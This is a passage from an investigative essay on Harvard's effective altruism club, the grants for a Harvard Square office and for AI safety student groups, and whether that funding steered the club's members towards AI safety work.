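HCEA was involved in planning the office but would not have run it. Jurkovic and Levin were two of the four volunteers who found the site and worked on the project in their spare time. When people suggested names for the office, Levin advised against including "EA", because a smart central office would invite accusations of hypocrisy from people who had not considered how much good offices help productivity.

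CEA signed a lease and started preparing the rooms. Then, according to Levin, Open Philanthropy said the grant was under review, and by spring 2023 CEA was trying to sublet the space to get the money back. Neither organisation answered Scott and Wall-Feng's questions about it. Yet Open Philanthropy's records show another grant for the same office that April.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
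|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | CEA | One-year temporary office for HAIST |
| August 2022 | $8,875,000 | CEA | Five-year lease and refurbishment in Harvard Square |
| April 2023 | $7,644,020 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Five-year lease and refurbishment in Harvard Square |

Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, gives the date of the first Harvard Square grant in *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space*. Open Philanthropy lists the second in *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space*. Its website has two entries for the second grant, with the same amount and almost the same description, so they are probably one award. In one of them, Open Philanthropy explains that both grants went to the same organisation, which had changed its name in between, but not whether the second grant added to the first or replaced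 it.

The second grant seems more likely to have replaced the first than to have added to it. Both were for a five-year lease and room for around 50 people, and the second was about $1.2 million smaller and came soon after the review. Together they would total $16.5 million, or about $66,000 a year for each of the 50 people, which is nearly the starting salary of a Campus Specialist. However, Open Philanthropy still lists the first grant at the full amount, and there is no sign that it took any of the money back. Without a statement from either side, the total is unclear.

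It is also unclear what happened to the space. When someone asked for news in June 2024, Ahmid, who had managed the project, replied that it "didn't pan out, unfortunately". But the builders evidently finished the office. *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*, a page by the architects Corgan, has photographs of a 14,382-square-foot office with a café, a podcast studio, a meditation room and a "conversation pit"-style sofa. The lighting follows the body's daily rhythms, and nearly all the materials are vegan. Columbia Construction's *Centre for Effective Altruism* places the office in the Abbot Building and mentions a roof terrace.

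CEA seems to have had trouble getting rid of the office. *The Abbot*, the landlord Regency Centers' page for prospective tenants, has data from 2025 and still lists CEA as the occupant of the fourth floor. In March 2025, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked in *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?* who would use a furnished office in Harvard Square, above a climbing gym and in the same building as a comedy club. The Abbot Building has both, so this was probably the space CEA had fitted out. Topaz and Covarrubias had not yet decided whether to lease it. They mainly wanted people working professionally on AI safety, but expected some students to use it too.

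The office therefore existed, but the effective altruism centre that Ahmid and Michel had planned did not open there. There is no sign that HCEA ever got its student area. In October 2024, Joris and colleagues at CEA were still looking for ways to help groups get rooms on campus, ideally shared with groups devoted to particular causes.

### A new source of coaching and money

In 2026 the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST) sought organisers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. It offered them coaching and up to $20,000 per group, more than twice the top of CEA's usual range for expenses ($9,000). Harvard organisers were therefore eligible, but this is not evidence that HCEA received a grant.

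## Did the funding steer the group towards AI safety?

Some of HCEA's money came from people who wanted more students to work on AI safety, and by 2022 many of its members were doing so. That alone doesn't show that the money was the reason. Funding steered the club, whether or not anyone intended it to, if members did more AI safety work than they would have with the same amount of money from funders who had no favourite cause.

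A funder could have steered the group towards AI safety by putting conditions on a grant, such as requiring a reading group on AI. It could have chosen to pay the organisers who cared most about AI, giving them the most time to shape the club. Or it could have made AI safety the easier option by offering offices, retreats and paid work that a student interested in malaria could not get. The sums that funders offered are mostly public, but conditions and selection are harder to check because the funders' agreements with Harvard students and the applications they turned down are not public.

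### Open Philanthropy's case for AI safety groups

Open Philanthropy favoured AI safety work. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel wrote that the money for student groups came from its longtermist budget, and that they wanted to fund groups focused on subjects such as AI safety and forecasting, as well as effective altruism groups. They named HAIST as one of the new efforts they were excited about. Bergal thought there was a lot to learn from trying such groups because few existed.

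Zabel, who gave most of the reasons, said that most people in the funders' circle who worked on longtermist projects had come to them through effective altruism's philosophical arguments. They found that route natural and had put years of effort and money into it, but Zabel doubted that someone new to the evidence about AI would choose it as the best way to recruit. A student recruited this way has to accept a general theory of doing good, then a view about future people, then a claim about AI, and the club loses anyone who rejects one of these. Most people already think human extinction would be terrible, with "no fancy philosophy needed", so a club could start with the danger of extinction.

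Some of the reasons were more practical. Zabel thought groups were strongest when their organisers knew and cared about the subject, and some good organisers care more about other subjects than effective altruism. People also associate effective altruism with cost-effectiveness and helping the global poor. Zabel did not think this was the best image for recruiting people to work on AI. Pay was also easier to explain at an AI safety club, because the technology industry pays well and the club does not claim to be the best use of money.

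This is mainly a case for funding other clubs alongside HCEA. It gives a funder little reason to turn an effective altruism club into an AI club, since Zabel argued that different students respond to different approaches. Bergal also said Open Philanthropy was still interested in funding effective altruism groups, including those focused mainly on present-day causes.

However, the funder cared what work the students went on to do. Zabel was happy to support anyone whose work seemed, on close inspection, to help longtermist projects. By that standard, a club whose members all went to work on malaria would have been a poor investment, even if it was eligible for a grant.

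The published criteria for choosing organisers, such as open-mindedness and knowledge of the group's subject, did not include a preferred cause. But Zabel hoped to avoid "accidentally funding organizers who are pretending to share our goals", and worried that such people might quietly use a group for another purpose. An applicant who cared mostly about global poverty could reasonably have concluded that it was better to talk about something else. Zabel's comments are the best evidence that selection may have favoured longtermists, though they concern the whole programme and not any decision about Harvard.

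The most generous offer was open only to people who wanted to improve the long-term future. Alongside the University Organizer Fellowship, Open Philanthropy launched the Century Fellowship, which gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years. Bergal hoped to use it partly for exceptional full-time organisers. There is no sign that anyone at HCEA held a Century Fellowship.

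### How much HCEA depended on its funders

Scott and Wall-Feng reported that most of HCEA's money came from larger effective altruism organisations, which could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. That money would be hard to replace from inside the university. *More Money, Uneven Gains* (Barak and Bartelme, 2026) reports that Harvard's student association gave a record $359,000 to 274 clubs in autumn 2026, an average of about $1,310 per club for the semester. At that rate, a club would need almost four years of grants to pay for one $10,000 weekend at Essex Woods, and the grants were probably smaller in 2022.

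The club's main course is much cheaper to run. The Arete group that Scott and Wall-Feng visited met in the common room of a student residence. HCEA was already running courses and public talks in 2015, seven years before Open Philanthropy had a programme for student groups. The club could therefore probably have survived without outside money, though it depended on it for retreats, travel and paid organisers.

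Paid organisers had more reason than the club to worry about a funder's opinion, because the money was part of their income. But none of the HCEA organisers quoted by Scott and Wall-Feng described a grant that required them to work on AI, and Open Philanthropy did not tie its grants for group expenses to particular items. The grant agreements could have included other conditions.

### What Huml and Jurkovic said about the club

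The best evidence that HCEA leaned towards AI comes from Zazie Huml, who led its global health work and was one of its four board members in spring 2023. Huml told Scott and Wall-Feng that when Huml joined, the club had "no major initiative" in global health or international development, and only "a couple people" working on animals. Global health, development and animals were three of the five main topics in the Arete course. As Huml remembered it, the club "was only focused on longtermism and AI". Huml had spent the previous semester thinking that its members had other interests and that it was "not my community".

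Nikola Jurkovic, the president, said that HCEA tried not to favour any particular problem. It aimed to give students the facts and some tools for making decisions, then let them judge for themselves. He guessed that more members worked on AI than on anything else, but pointed out that students interested in other causes had their own clubs, such as Harvard College Animal Advocates. HCEA itself had no AI safety programme.

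Both accounts could be right. The Arete course covered a range of causes, and the section that Scott and Wall-Feng watched spent its time on global health and which of four charities to support. But if most of the active side groups were about AI, a student could finish the course and find little to do on other causes.

Huml's later experience counts against a strict version of the claim that the funding steered the group towards AI safety. Someone in the club said that resources would be available to anyone who took the initiative, and Huml went on to lead several global health projects. One studied the sources of lead exposure in poorer countries and was run with the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project. Huml did not entirely share the movement's values, but called it "an incredible platform" with money and access to experts.

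So the club would support work unrelated to AI, even while Open Philanthropy was still the main funder of student organisers. But Huml had nearly given up on HCEA before that conversation. Other students with the same interests may have left without having a similar conversation, and they would not have been on the board when reporters asked about it. Scott and Wall-Feng also don't say who paid for Huml's projects.

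### Whether the interest in AI came before the money

Alternatively, HCEA's organisers may have already thought AI was the most important problem and used the money for what they wanted to do anyway. The founding of HAIST is the best test of this because it was the main new AI project started by people around the club.

Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded HAIST in spring 2022, after Harvard students had spent a full semester handing out copies of *The Precipice*, running reading groups and holding weekly dinners about threats to humanity's survival. In the book, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that uncontrolled AI will cause human extinction in the next century at one in ten. The founders then wrote individually to people they knew were interested in AI safety, mostly because they had read the book or taken Arete or a course on AI safety. Nearly all of them joined. HAIST soon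 had at least 15 active members, who met for two hours over dinner on Mondays and spent about half of that time silently reading research.

Davies had his own reason for starting HAIST. He told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that he had begun doing machine learning research and come across arguments that powerful AI systems might seriously endanger humanity. HAIST was the intellectual community he wished he had had then. Its founders wanted it separate from effective altruism because they thought a club about AI safety could have a clearer purpose and attract people with different motives. Zabel made much the same argument in August 2023, so the students may have influenced the funder as much as it influenced them.

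Most of the money intended for AI safety at Harvard came after HAIST had started. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant for HAIST's office in August 2022, and Davies's stipend was part of that autumn's round. ChatGPT, which made the risks of AI a popular subject, did not come out until November.

Pollack's grant came in February 2022, around the time HAIST began. The grant was for effective altruism organising, and Open Philanthropy recorded it under its work on building a community concerned with global catastrophic risks. Pollack later spent part of it on HAIST with Open Philanthropy's approval, which suggests that this spending was not a condition of the grant. We do not know whether Open Philanthropy would have agreed as readily to an animal welfare club.

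Jurkovic, who also helped to start HAIST, believed in the cause. In a July 2022 comment on the EA Forum, Jurkovic argued that existential risks were among the most likely causes of death for people of college age. Jurkovic assumed a 50 per cent chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and at least a 10 per cent chance of dying if it arrived. The resulting estimate, given without the calculation, was a risk of death from AI of around one in 6,000 over the next few years, close to the risks from suicide and from road accidents. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to work on AI safety even without being paid.

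The dates make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's student programme created the group's interest in AI. The funding could still have influenced the group earlier, because CEA was already paying for organisers at Harvard in 2021, and most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy. The students had also learned their priorities from a movement that Open Philanthropy largely funded. If Open Philanthropy preferred to pay organisers who shared its goals, we would expect them to have cared about AI beforehand, so their sincerity is not evidence against such a preference. A list of the Harvard students it turned down and their interests would be much better evidence.

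Funding probably mattered most to how fast the AI work grew. In autumn 2022 HAIST and its MIT counterpart received more than 230 applications for an introductory course and placed about 130 people in 13 weekly reading groups, roughly three times as many as took Arete. More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the AI groups, several of them nearly full time, and they ran two retreats with 85 guests in total. Unpaid students could have kept a Monday reading group going, but they could hardly have run a programme of this size.

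### Separate money for AI safety students

From 2023, Open Philanthropy supported HAIST mainly through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which Davies and Levin had helped found. Open Philanthropy first gave $387,741 for the initiative's courses and outreach, including help for the Harvard and MIT student groups. It then gave $550,000 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023), and a similar amount for MIT. The two groups shared the next grant, described in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024).

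| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $387,741 | AI safety courses and outreach, including support for the Harvard and MIT groups |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Running costs and office space for MIT's group |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs for the Harvard and MIT groups |

The 2024 grant was almost the same size as the two grants from late 2023 combined, which total $1,162,470, so it was not a big increase. If the groups split the new money in the same proportions as before, Harvard's share was about $554,000.

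None of these AI safety grants went to HCEA, and they were far larger than HCEA could expect. The 2023 Harvard grant was about 60 times $9,000, the top of CEA's usual range for a large effective altruism group. The comparison is a little unfair, since CEA's figure covers a year of food, rooms and similar costs, while the AI safety grants could also pay for staff and offices. But a student choosing where to spend ten hours a week would have noticed the difference. There is more evidence for this influence on HCEA's members than for any other way that money could have steered them.

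Support for ordinary AI safety clubs moved to Kairos in July 2025. Under the terms in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group gets $500 to start with, then longer-term funding for costs such as meals and room bookings, based on a budget the organisers draw up with a mentor. Some graduate students can also receive a stipend. Covarrubias and Topaz said groups would receive about as much as they had from Open Philanthropy.

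In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million in funding over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The money is for all its work, including research training, workshops and student groups. Pathfinder had by then grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and Kairos planned to start new groups at top universities. Harvard already had a group, which could also apply to Pathfinder.

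### What the split did to HCEA

A separate, well-funded AI safety club seems to have helped HCEA somewhat by giving students who cared only about AI somewhere else to go. It also seems to have taken some of HCEA's best organisers.

HAIST's first members came largely from people Harvard's effective altruists had already reached. Pollack had left HCEA's organising team by spring 2023, and Levin was on leave from the university-wide group. But Jurkovic stayed on to lead HCEA after helping to start HAIST, and Nick Gabrieli was still teaching Arete while receiving an Open Philanthropy stipend. HAIST also soon found its own recruits, many of whom might never have joined HCEA. It advertised in computer science and mathematics courses, where it talked more about interesting technical problems than about altruism.

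Effective altruism groups at other universities struggled. Looking back on 2025, CEA reported that it had revived several groups at its pilot universities, including Stanford's. It did not name Harvard's among them. AI safety clubs may have drawn people away from the groups that needed reviving, but the collapse of FTX and the end of stipends could also explain their decline.

HCEA's recent programmes are broad. In autumn 2025 Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism used examples of past progress, such as the eradication of smallpox and the abolitionist movement, to introduce the Arete Fellowship, none of them about AI. Only two of the five subjects in the club's research programme with MIT students are about AI. Students also no longer have to go through effective altruism first to learn about AI safety. AISST, as HAIST is now called, was taking applications for its own technical and policy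 courses in spring 2026, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

CEA now has its own reasons to want HCEA to stay general. Joris and colleagues wanted pilot groups to teach ideas such as impartiality and a willingness to change one's mind, and hoped that graduates would go into fields from AI safety to global development. They thought students needed somewhere to test their views before committing to a cause, even at universities where clubs for particular causes were doing well. HCEA would also lose its eligibility for CEA's group grants if it became an AI safety club today, so the clearest known condition on its funding discourages it from specialising in AI.

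HCEA was already broadening its focus while Open Philanthropy funded it, so it did not simply follow its funders, towards AI under Open Philanthropy and back again under CEA. Arete was already a general course in 2023, and Huml's global health projects began almost two years before CEA took over the funding.
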